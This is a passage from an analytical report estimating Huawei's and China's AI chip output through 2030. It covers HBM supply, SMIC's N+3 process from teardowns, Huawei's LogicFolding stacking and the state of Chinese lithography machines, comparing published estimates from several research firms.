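It then converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on paper. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 flagship, can do 1,000 trillion, so it counts as about half an H100. Its predecessor, the 910C, comes out at about 0.8, because Huawei built it from much larger dies. Multiplying through gives the last column of this table:

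| Source of memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Half of Huawei's chips don't use HBM. The 950PR appears to use something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones and laptops. It moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the HBM version. Huawei intends it for the stage when a model processes a prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. It is less suitable for generating the answer.

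Foreign HBM accounts for about 43% of Huawei's computing power in 2026, and most of that HBM comes from a stockpile that Huawei cannot replenish. On 2 December 2024, the United States announced controls on HBM sales to China, with full compliance due on 31 December. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). Including earlier purchases and stacks from other suppliers, China accumulated about 13 million.

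Epoch AI estimates what remains as follows:

1. It assumes that 80% of the stockpile went to Huawei. At 16 gigabytes a stack, that is about 166 million gigabytes.
2. It subtracts the memory in 300,000 Ascend 910Bs (64 gigabytes each) and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs (128 gigabytes each) from late 2024 and 2025. Allowing for a fifth of the packages to fail, those used about 122 million gigabytes.
3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes, with the same failure rate, are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.
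4. It adds 150,000 chips because Huawei used smuggled HBM for part of its 2025 production, which left more of the stockpile for 2026.

Epoch AI models the stockpile as running out in 2026. Huawei would then depend on Chinese memory and whatever it can smuggle.

The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI infers them from unusual revenue at two distributors and calls them highly speculative. They make up a small part of the 2026 total, and that total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

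Comparing peak speeds probably overstates how close Huawei's chips come to Nvidia's. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100 in practice, compared with 80% on paper. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

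### Chinese HBM in 2028 and 2030

For later years, Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers a month CXMT will devote to HBM at the end of each year: 5,000 in 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. It assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei, and that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

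Two timing assumptions cut Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Epoch AI treats the wafer figures as rates that CXMT reaches only at the end of each year, and it allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. If CXMT expanded early in the year instead, Huawei could have had several hundred thousand more chips, but it would still have been far behind Nvidia.

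With these assumptions, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM rises from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to just under a million in 2028. Nvidia's output rises to nearly 100 million, so Huawei's would be about 1% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much as Huawei. The 1% figure excludes chips with slower memory, but making 750,000 of those again, as in 2026, would add less than half a percentage point.

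The gap has two parts, which change in opposite directions:

| | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

China closes most of the memory gap in two years. Nvidia keeps its lead because its chips have far more computing power per gigabyte of memory, but that ratio depends partly on a design decision it hasn't made. Nvidia first planned to give its Rubin Ultra chip a terabyte of HBM, but a worldwide shortage has made it consider much less, and Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. If Nvidia used a terabyte, the same supply of HBM would equip only about a quarter as many chips, and its lead over Huawei would fall to roughly 25 times with no increase in Huawei's own production.

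Memory speed is a fairer measure for some work, including generating long answers. By that measure, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

Epoch AI also estimates an optimistic case for 2030. It assumes that all Chinese makers together start 2 million wafers of ordinary memory and HBM a month by the end of that year, well above one estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. HBM capacity would then be 18 times that of late 2026, and Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

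That is 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, and Nvidia will presumably be making more by 2030. It is also between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's 2026 output, so a buyer who needed only today's quantities would have an alternative by 2030. But this scenario requires Huawei's output to grow 12- to 18-fold between 2028 and 2030, and it relies on guesses about the speed and memory of a chip for which Huawei has published no specifications. Epoch AI presents it as one scenario and doesn't give it a probability.

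In all of these estimates HBM is the limit. If China runs short of logic dies or packaging first, they are too high.

### Other estimates of Huawei's output

| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2026 | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM | Not given |
| McGuire, December 2025, median case | 1 million | Under 3% in 2026, 1% in 2027 |
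| McGuire, December 2025, high case | 2 million | About 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | Under 4% in 2026; about 1% in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone |

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compares the computing power of Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. McGuire multiplied plausible production numbers by the chip performance in each company's published plans. He assumed that Nvidia's production would grow by 50% a year, from 4.5 million chips in 2025 to about 10 million in 2027. He calculates that even if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's computing power.

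McGuire's shares agree well with Epoch AI's, but his chip counts look low. He called 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 a "very aggressive" assumption, twice the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had forecast 805,000 three months earlier, and Epoch AI also puts the 2025 total at 800,000. His intended upper bound was therefore about right, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 falls halfway between his two cases. The error has little effect on the shares because Nvidia's output is so much larger.

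Patel and colleagues underestimated Huawei's 2026 output because they dismissed LPDDR memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei went on to plan half of its 2026 chips around similar memory, and although those chips are worse, they still add to its output. The CIA had made a similar mistake about low-grade Soviet uranium ore. Patel and colleagues also expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, although that estimate is for a different chip.

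The Substrate's *Where will China get its compute in 2026?* covered every source of chips, including imports, and forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 Nvidia B300s, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% of that would come from H200s, an older Nvidia chip that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let China buy, and about a quarter from Huawei chips made in China. A B300 has around 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so Huawei's share is roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's figure.

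Imports also seem to have fallen short. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) described H200 deliveries as highly uncertain and forecast that domestic products would take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. Because that market is short of supply, this share is evidence of what Chinese buyers can get rather than of how much China makes.

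Two of these groups openly favour American export controls. McGuire argues in the subtitle that the controls should remain, and Patel and colleagues want the government to tighten them and add CXMT to its trade blacklist. Epoch AI doesn't recommend either, but concludes that the controls have made it far harder for Huawei to compete. The likely direction of any bias is unclear, because an advocate of controls can cite a low estimate of Huawei's output as evidence that they work, and a high estimate of its potential output as evidence that they are needed. Epoch AI and McGuire both publish their assumptions, so the shares they estimate are easier to trust than the arguments based on them.

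### Whether SMIC can make enough logic dies

Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below as 45,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these estimates conservative. Huawei is also building its own fabs, and according to some reports, their combined output could exceed SMIC's by 2026.

On these figures, logic dies should be plentiful. A 12-inch wafer has room for about 140 Ascend 950-sized dies. If a third of them work and each chip needs two, a wafer provides about 23 chips. Huawei could then make the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate from fewer than 4,000 wafers a month, or about 6% of SMIC's forecast advanced capacity.

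Patel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They calculated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to about 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's 2026 output. If that is right, the HBM shortage is holding China at 4%, while its logic plants could support several times as much.

SMIC's 7nm capacity is a more immediate constraint on China's AI chipmakers than chip design, according to Liang and Li (July 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). James (2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*) calls SMIC the only Chinese foundry at 7nm and reports that it is raising prices, which would be expected if its customers have no alternative. SMIC expects the AI chip supply chain to stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply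 chain will remain tight through 2027*).

Several things could explain the gap between these reports and the forecast. Phone processors may be taking most of the advanced wafers, since small dies are more profitable on a process with many defects. The yield of large dies may be well below a third. Or SMIC may have built less advanced capacity than SemiAnalysis expected. The Chinese government could change the first most easily, by telling SMIC to make fewer phone chips. The other two would take longer to fix, and if either is true, more Chinese HBM would raise output more slowly than Epoch AI's model implies.

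SMIC could also expand faster. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a case in which foundries such as SMIC double their wafer capacity and Huawei uses advanced packaging to make up for its older process. The extra chips would still need memory.

### What changed in late 2026

Huawei is now ahead of its published schedule. It had planned to release the Ascend 950DT, the version with HBM, in the fourth quarter of 2026. By June it intended to have the chip running in its own cloud in August, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). In September it said the next chip, the 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, according to Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*.

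McGuire had predicted that Huawei could not make a chip better than the H200 until late 2027, which may prove too late by most of a year. Epoch AI's estimate for 2027 may be somewhat low, because it assumes a mix of chips based on the old schedule. But as long as HBM is the limit, the 960DT adds to total output only if it does more computing per gigabyte than the 950DT, or if its early date means that Huawei has found more HBM than outsiders think. Extra HBM would matter more, and the number of chips Huawei ships in the first half of 2027 should help show whether Huawei has it.

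CXMT also announced mass production of a new generation of memory in September, along with two larger LPDDR chips. That could help Huawei make more processors without HBM, though CXMT's phone and computer customers will want the same chips during a worldwide shortage.

### China's total output

Like Huawei, the Chinese companies Cambricon, Biren, Baidu, Alibaba and MetaX design AI chips to sell or use themselves. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's domestic production at about 80%, which makes the national total for 2026 about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or a little under 5% of Nvidia's total. If Huawei's output were at the top of Epoch AI's range, the national total would be about 7.5% of Nvidia's.

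Nvidia buys only about half of the world's HBM. Most of the rest goes to other designers outside China, such as Google and AMD. If they get as much computing from each gigabyte as Nvidia does, the world's output in 2026 is about 44 million H100-equivalents, of which China makes roughly 2.5%. By this rough calculation, comparisons with Nvidia alone overstate China's share of world production by about a factor of two.

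ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total stock of computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, compared with about 20 million worldwide. Besides domestic chips, China's total includes imports and smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at roughly a third of the total through 2025. At 2026 rates, a year of domestic production would add about 40% to China's stock, while a year of Nvidia's production would more than double the world's stock.

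Longer forecasts are scarce. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li 2026) reports a forecast that China will reach 66% self-sufficiency in advanced nodes by 2035. Taken literally, that would still leave China dependent on foreign plants for about a third of its needs. The figure is hard to use without knowing which nodes count as advanced, because China could supply most of its own 7 nm chips well before it could make chips comparable to TSMC's newest.

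Demand is also growing. McGuire reports that the computing power used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, it would be almost 18 times larger after two years. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of chips made with Chinese HBM to grow about eightfold between 2026 and 2028. If both estimates hold, China will make far more chips in 2028 than in 2026, but a year's production with Chinese HBM will be enough for fewer frontier training runs.

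## Chip teardowns: what SMIC makes without EUV machines

Much of the public evidence on SMIC's manufacturing comes from teardowns of Huawei's phones. In a teardown, analysts open a chip, photograph its circuits, cut thin slices from it and measure the transistors and wires under an electron microscope. Two competing research firms, SemiAnalysis and TechInsights, have done this with the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that Huawei launched in late 2025.

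### What a teardown can establish

TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* covers the spacing of the transistors' fins and gates, the spacing of the wires in every layer, the size of the vertical connections between layers, and the masks SMIC used to print them. An analyst can use these measurements to identify the process and work out how densely it packs transistors. SMIC publishes no roadmap for these processes, and outsiders disagreed before the teardown about whether the Kirin 9030 was a 5 nm chip, a 6 nm chip or an improved version of SMIC's older 7 nm.

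Teardowns can also show who made the parts. According to Epoch AI, one teardown found TSMC logic dies and foreign HBM in Huawei's Ascend 910C. Ahmad and Wagner of SemiAnalysis found memory from both Samsung and CXMT in the Kirin 9030 phones.

Ahmad and Wagner could tell double patterning from quadruple patterning in the slices, but not whether the pattern was printed with DUV or EUV light. People believe SMIC has no EUV machines mainly because of export controls. The quadruple patterning is consistent with that belief, because a fab with EUV would have little reason to use it.

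Analysts also can't measure yield, cost or volume from a teardown and can only infer them. Dies that fail never leave the factory, so the same phone could come from a process with a yield of 20% or 90%. SMIC could be losing money on each wafer, and Huawei could have made a hundred thousand of the chips or ten million. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expects "significant yield challenges" on the newest process, according to Tom's Hardware, but he is inferring this from how hard it looks to make wires so close together.

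### From N+1 to N+3

SMIC has developed three generations of 7 nm-class process, called N+1, N+2 and N+3. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that N+1 chips were shipping. N+2 followed in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, Huawei's first flagship phone processor since losing access to TSMC. N+2 is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's first 7 nm process, N7 (heise online, *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*). Huawei used N+2 for two more generations of phone chips before moving to N+3 in the Kirin 9030.

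Ahmad and Wagner compared N+3 with TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. The table gives the most important dimensions. Metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next, and gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next. Cell height is the height of a standard cell, the small block of transistors that designers repeat across the chip.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
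|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest metal pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The densities depend almost entirely on two of these rows, gate pitch and cell height. Multiplying them gives 12,996 nm² for N+3 and 13,680 nm² for N6. The N6 area is 5% larger, which matches N+3's 5% higher density. The density of 93 for N+2 is calculated the same way, assuming that N+2 uses the space inside its cells about as well as the other two.

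SMIC got this density partly by printing finer patterns and partly by changing the layout of the cells. It puts the electrical contact directly above the transistor's gate, whereas N6 puts it to one side. It also uses only two fins per transistor, which saves space but weakens the current. TSMC offers N6 customers a second set of cells with three fins for the parts of a chip that must be fast. Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin 9030.

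TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) concluded that N+3 was significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner agree, putting TSMC's 5 nm process at about 138 million transistors per square millimetre. TechInsights and Ahmad and Wagner's firm compete for customers and each did its own measurements, so the result is fairly secure.

Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. That could raise China's output even if the processes don't improve.

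### A tighter pitch than Intel's

The tightest wires on N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm, which puts them closer together than the 36 nm wires in Panther Lake, a processor Intel makes on 18A, its most advanced process. This finding got the most attention in 2026. Ahmad and Wagner put the comparison in their headline but then called it cherry-picked.

The wires with a 32.5 nm pitch are in the lowest wiring layer and make short connections inside a single cell. Intel could have used a 32 nm pitch in that layer but didn't need to, because it delivers power through the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front, and it chose less dense, faster cells for Panther Lake. SMIC delivers power from the front and has to place its wires closer together to reach even a moderate density. By Ahmad and Wagner's figures, N+3 is still 38% less dense than 18A's most compact cells.

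The gap in efficiency is larger. Apple's low-power phone core does 20% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, or about 5.4 times as much work for the same energy. Some of the difference comes from the design of Huawei's cores, which resemble Arm's designs of 2021. The rest comes from transistors that need a higher voltage to reach a given speed, which measuring wire spacing would not reveal. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* likewise notes that greater density does not by itself improve performance or efficiency.

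For AI chips, poor efficiency mostly means higher electricity bills and more cooling, which a government could pay for if it wanted the chips badly enough.

### How far behind SMIC is

Nvidia's newest chips use TSMC's N3P process, which has about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, almost exactly twice as many as N+3. Ahmad and Wagner projected two successors to N+3 by working out how much further SMIC could shrink each dimension. Their projections are estimates of what is possible with DUV, not measurements.

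| Process | When | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N5 | 2020 | about 138 |
| SMIC N+2 | 2023 | about 93 |
| SMIC N+3 | 2025 | 113 |
| TSMC N3P | In Nvidia's 2026 chips | 224 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | Probably in AI chips in late 2028 | about 137 |
| TSMC A16 (planned) | By 2028 | Over 250 |
| TSMC A14 (planned) | By 2029 | Not given |
| SMIC N+5 (projected) | Around 2030 | 164 |

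The A16 figure is half of what Epoch AI expects from two stacked A16 layers. The comparison between the two companies is approximate because the usual density calculation works poorly for the mixed cells in TSMC's 3 nm processes.

Another measure of the gap is how much earlier TSMC reached the same density. In 2023, SMIC's N+2 matched TSMC's 7 nm process from 2018, a lag of five years. TSMC's 5 nm process, which went into production in 2020, was denser than N+3, so SMIC was at least five years behind in 2025. N+4 would match that 5 nm process, and if it reaches AI chips in late 2028, SMIC will be eight years behind.

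So the lag in years is growing even though the density ratio is staying at about two or falling slightly, because TSMC is improving more slowly than it used to. If N+2 is a fair stand-in for TSMC's first 7 nm process, TSMC's density rose by about 22% a year from 2018 to 2020, but only about 8% a year from its 5 nm process to the N3P in Nvidia's 2026 chips. (The true recent rate is somewhat higher, because AMD is already using a newer TSMC process.) Doubling density takes about three and a half years at 22% a year and nine years at 8%.

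The performance of whole AI chips shows the opposite pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia now and will still be about four years behind in 2028. Huawei's Ascend 950, from 2026, has half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, from 2022, and its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to Nvidia's B200, from late 2024. But Nvidia's chips are improving so fast that a four-year lag means a growing gap in performance. On paper, Nvidia's best chip is now about 7 times as powerful as Huawei's, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027.

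For an ownership scheme, the lag is a measure of when China could copy today's best chips, and the ratio is a measure of how much worse off a buyer would be with Chinese chips at any given time. Neither would keep fabrication concentrated, because a foundry with half the density can compensate by using twice as much silicon, as long as it has the wafers and enough of its dies work.

### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

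The yield formula, e^(−A×D), gives an idea of how much Huawei gained by going from the 665 mm² dies of the Ascend 910C to the 400 mm² dies of the Ascend 950. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70% for a Kirin phone chip of 137 mm². Nobody outside the companies knows the true figure, but this one implies a defect density D of 0.26 per square centimetre:

0.70 = e^(−1.37×D), so D = 0.357 / 1.37 = 0.26

With the same defect density, the two AI dies compare as follows. Each chip needs two dies.

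| | 665 mm² die | 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | about 80 | about 140 |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 49 |
| Chips per wafer | 7 | 24 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 5.7 | 12 |

Huawei gets more than three times as many chips from a wafer. Each chip has less computing power, about 0.5 H100-equivalents instead of 0.8, so the computing power per wafer only roughly doubles.

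On a better process, with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, going from 665 to 400 mm² would increase the usable silicon per wafer by only about 37%. Large dies therefore waste less silicon on such a process, and Nvidia still uses dies near the maximum size that lithography machines can print. The formula also somewhat underestimates the yield of large AI dies, because designers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip.

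### More exposures and larger packages

SMIC's most direct way forward is more multipatterning. On N+3, only the lowest wiring layer appears to need quadruple patterning. The layers above it have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, close to the limit of double patterning. To reach N+4, Ahmad and Wagner expect SMIC to shrink these to about 36 and 35 nm, which would probably require quadruple patterning for both. SMIC could relax one of the pitches, but designers would then have less freedom in routing wires. Moving to N+4 this way would increase density by about 20%.

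N+5 would require a new step, in which SMIC thins the wafer and moves the power wiring to the back, as Intel has done. Ahmad and Wagner think each step is plausible, but that together the steps make N+4 harder than N+3 was, and N+5 harder still. They expect N+5 to cost far more than processes of similar density at companies with EUV.

Huawei's plans for the next two years depend more on packaging than on transistor density. It wants the Ascend 970 to have four times the performance of the 950. If density rose by 20%, the remaining factor of about 3.3 would have to come mostly from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies have lower yields, and larger packages have more connections that can fail. Every failed package wastes good logic dies and scarce HBM. TSMC is moving quickly in packaging too, and plans packages with 14 times the area of the largest printable die by 2028, up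 from 5.5 times in 2026.

Huawei also connects more chips together. Its next AI system is designed to link up to 8,192, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection at that size, so performance will depend heavily on how well the software confines traffic to nearby chips.

### LogicFolding

In May 2026 Huawei (2026) announced LogicFolding, a method of stacking circuits vertically. He Tingbo, who runs its semiconductor business, presented it as part of a "Tau scaling law", under which engineers should try to shorten the time signals take to travel instead of shrinking transistors. In an ordinary chip, signals cross the die on long wires, with amplifiers along the way that use space and power. LogicFolding splits a circuit between two dies and joins them face to face, copper pad to copper pad, so that short vertical connections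 replace some of those wires. This technique, called hybrid bonding, allows far more connections than the solder bumps in most HBM. For a 4 cm² chip, the number rises from about 12,000 to over a million, according to an engineer quoted in TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*.

Huawei released the first mass-produced logic-folding chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a folding phone on 7 September, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026). Teardowns followed within weeks. 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) describes two dies of about 121 mm² each. Bùi notes in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper die appears to be N+3 and the lower one N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. About 80,000 vertical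 connections run through the lower die and take up 8% of its usable area.

The first version is less ambitious than the idea. Downing (2026) points out in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* that the lower die is mostly cache (fast memory close to the processor) and input and output circuits. Bùi adds that the main blocks do span both dies, with a core's arithmetic units on top and its cache directly below. The design is similar to one AMD already sells, but with denser connections.

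Huawei says stacking raised density from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, but these figures are not comparable with the others in this section. Huawei's figure for the flat Kirin 9030 Pro is 37% higher than Ahmad and Wagner's for the same process, and its figure for the stacked chip counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Huawei used twice the silicon to get 54% more transistors over the same area.

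Huawei reports that the main processor core uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher top speed, but Epoch AI found that these figures describe two different settings. The power figure compares the new chip at 0.9 volts and 2.5 GHz with the old one at 1.1 volts and 2.75 GHz. A chip's switching power rises with its speed and with the square of its voltage, so the lower settings alone would save about 39%. Stacking helps because it apparently lets the chip do the same work at those settings.

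Outside opinion is divided. Hutcheson (2026) wrote in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, for TechInsights, that there was "little new here". The brokerage Bernstein called it an underestimated breakthrough and estimated that it had cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three, 凤凰网 reports. Only the most expensive of the three main Mate 90 phones Huawei released in October has the chip, according to Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*. That might reflect low yields, high costs or ordinary marketing.

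### Stacking AI chips

Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in AI chips from about 2030, starting with the Ascend 990, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. It has brought other Ascend chips forward, so the date could move. But AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they produce more heat, which gets trapped between the layers. A phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds. In a September paper, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026), He Tingbo replies that stacking reduces heat because it shortens the wires, and moving signals uses most of a chip's energy, but her measurements come from phone chips.

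Yield is the other difficulty. TechSoda reports that Huawei bonds whole wafers together, which means it can't pair good dies with each other. Both dies in a stack have to work, so even if every bond succeeded, a stack of two 400 mm² dies would have the same 12% yield as a single 800 mm² die. About two-thirds of the good dies would be bonded to bad ones.

Testing dies first and bonding only the good ones would avoid most of this waste. TechSoda quotes an engineer who says the machines for this are under strict export controls, but Epoch AI lists them as uncontrolled. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei can avoid the worst of the yield problem, and the 2030 plan is more realistic than the 12% figure suggests.

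A stacked chip could also do more computing with each gigabyte of HBM, Huawei's scarcest component. But it would need at least twice as many logic dies, and SMIC's customers are already competing for its advanced wafers.

TSMC's customers can stack denser layers in the same way. AMD's MI450X, a 2026 AI chip, puts a die made on TSMC's 2 nm process on top of an N3P die. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that it has 460 million transistors per square millimetre by Huawei's counting method, which gives 295 million for Huawei's 2031 target. Qualcomm, whose best phone chips are made by TSMC, will reportedly license Huawei's LogicFolding patents, according to Downing. Nvidia expects to ship its Feynman chips in 2028, reportedly with two layers of A16 logic. Epoch AI puts the layers' combined density at over 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times that of the unstacked N+4 chips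 Huawei should have by then.

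## Reports on Chinese lithography machines

SMIC makes its advanced chips on imported lithography machines. If ASML stopped selling and servicing them, China would need its own, and several Chinese groups are trying to build them. The evidence on their progress is much weaker than that on SMIC's chips, because outsiders can't buy the machines and take them apart. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, company displays at trade fairs and announcements by state bodies.

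Outsiders have measured very little about China's lithography machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, nobody has publicly shown the country's most important new machine or disclosed its speed or accuracy. Details also change as outlets repeat one another's reports. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that a Chinese lithography project was code-named Mount Everest. TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025) uses the name for an EUV project, while Tom's Hardware uses it for an immersion DUV machine.

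### Five stages of development

It helps to ask which stage of development each report describes:

1. Light source: a laboratory can produce light of the right wavelength.
2. Complete prototype: the light source, optics, moving stages and control software work together in one machine.
3. Working chip: the machine has printed the layers of a chip that functions.
4. Trial in a fab: a chipmaker runs the machine on its own line and adjusts it until the yield is acceptable.
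5. Volume production: chipmakers use a number of these machines to produce saleable wafers every day.

Headlines often don't distinguish between the last two stages. In July 2026 several outlets reported that China had begun "mass production" of immersion machines, meaning that a factory had started building them, about five in the first year. None reported that a chipmaker was using the machines to make chips in volume.

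| Effort | Furthest stage reported | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE's 90 nm dry DUV machine | Volume production | The company's own statement |
| Yuliangsheng and Aishengna's 28 nm immersion DUV machine | Trial in a fab | Anonymous sources, several outlets |
| EUV machine in Shenzhen | Prototype, no working chips | Anonymous sources, mainly one outlet |
| Harbin Institute of Technology's 100-watt EUV source | Light source | Trade press |
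| Langdao Silex's 15-watt EUV source | Light source | Company specifications |
| Tsinghua University's accelerator-based EUV source | Academic project | Trade press |

### SMEE's record

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) is China's established maker of lithography machines. The most advanced one it ships, the SSA600, is a "dry" DUV machine (with no water between the lens and the wafer) suitable for 90 nm chips. According to TrendForce, SMEE said in May 2025 that the machine had entered mass production. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a 2025 commentary from the American think tank CSIS, reports that SMEE had only 4% of the world market for the simplest class of machine, which is used for old types of chip.

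SMEE announced an immersion machine for 28 nm chips, the SSA800, in 2023. A state media outlet reported that SMEE had developed it successfully, then deleted the claim, and no fab has put the machine into service, according to Tom's Hardware. In December 2025 the government awarded SMEE a contract worth about $16 million for a much less advanced machine, with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay error (the misalignment between one layer and the layer below) of 15 nm. That error may be tolerable at 110 nm resolution, but it would ruin a chip made on SMIC's N+2 process, where the tightest wires repeat every 40 nm.

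SMEE made two claims in 2026 that are hard to reconcile. In March, its staff at the SEMICON China trade fair described its technology as "100 percent in-house" and in mass production, according to City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that in November SMEE showed new machines and put the Chinese share of key components in its chipmaking systems at over 90%. The two figures may describe different machines. Both could be true of a 90 nm machine, in which case they wouldn't show whether SMEE can build an immersion one.

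SMEE also said at the March fair that its 28 nm immersion machine, the SSA800, was in the last stage of customer validation, according to a Chinese post that TrendForce cites. According to Asia Times, the Chinese trade outlet ICSmart contradicted this in May, citing a foundry source who said the machine had not entered any commercial fab and still seemed to be in tests at a Shanghai research centre. ICSmart also dismissed an online claim that the machine was achieving yields of 90 to 95%.

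In April, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to cut off China's supply of immersion machines, and ICSmart issued its denial a month later. Asia Times observes that Chinese commentators said much less about domestic equipment after the bill was introduced. Before then they had good reason to exaggerate, but afterwards good news might have helped the bill's supporters. Chinese denials made after the bill therefore need as much caution as the earlier boasts.

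### The immersion machine at SMIC

The strongest evidence concerns a machine from Yuliangsheng, a company founded in Shanghai in 2022. One of its owners is SiCarrier, a Shenzhen equipment maker that several outlets link to Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28 nm immersion machine, and compared it with the NXT:1950i, which ASML launched in 2008.

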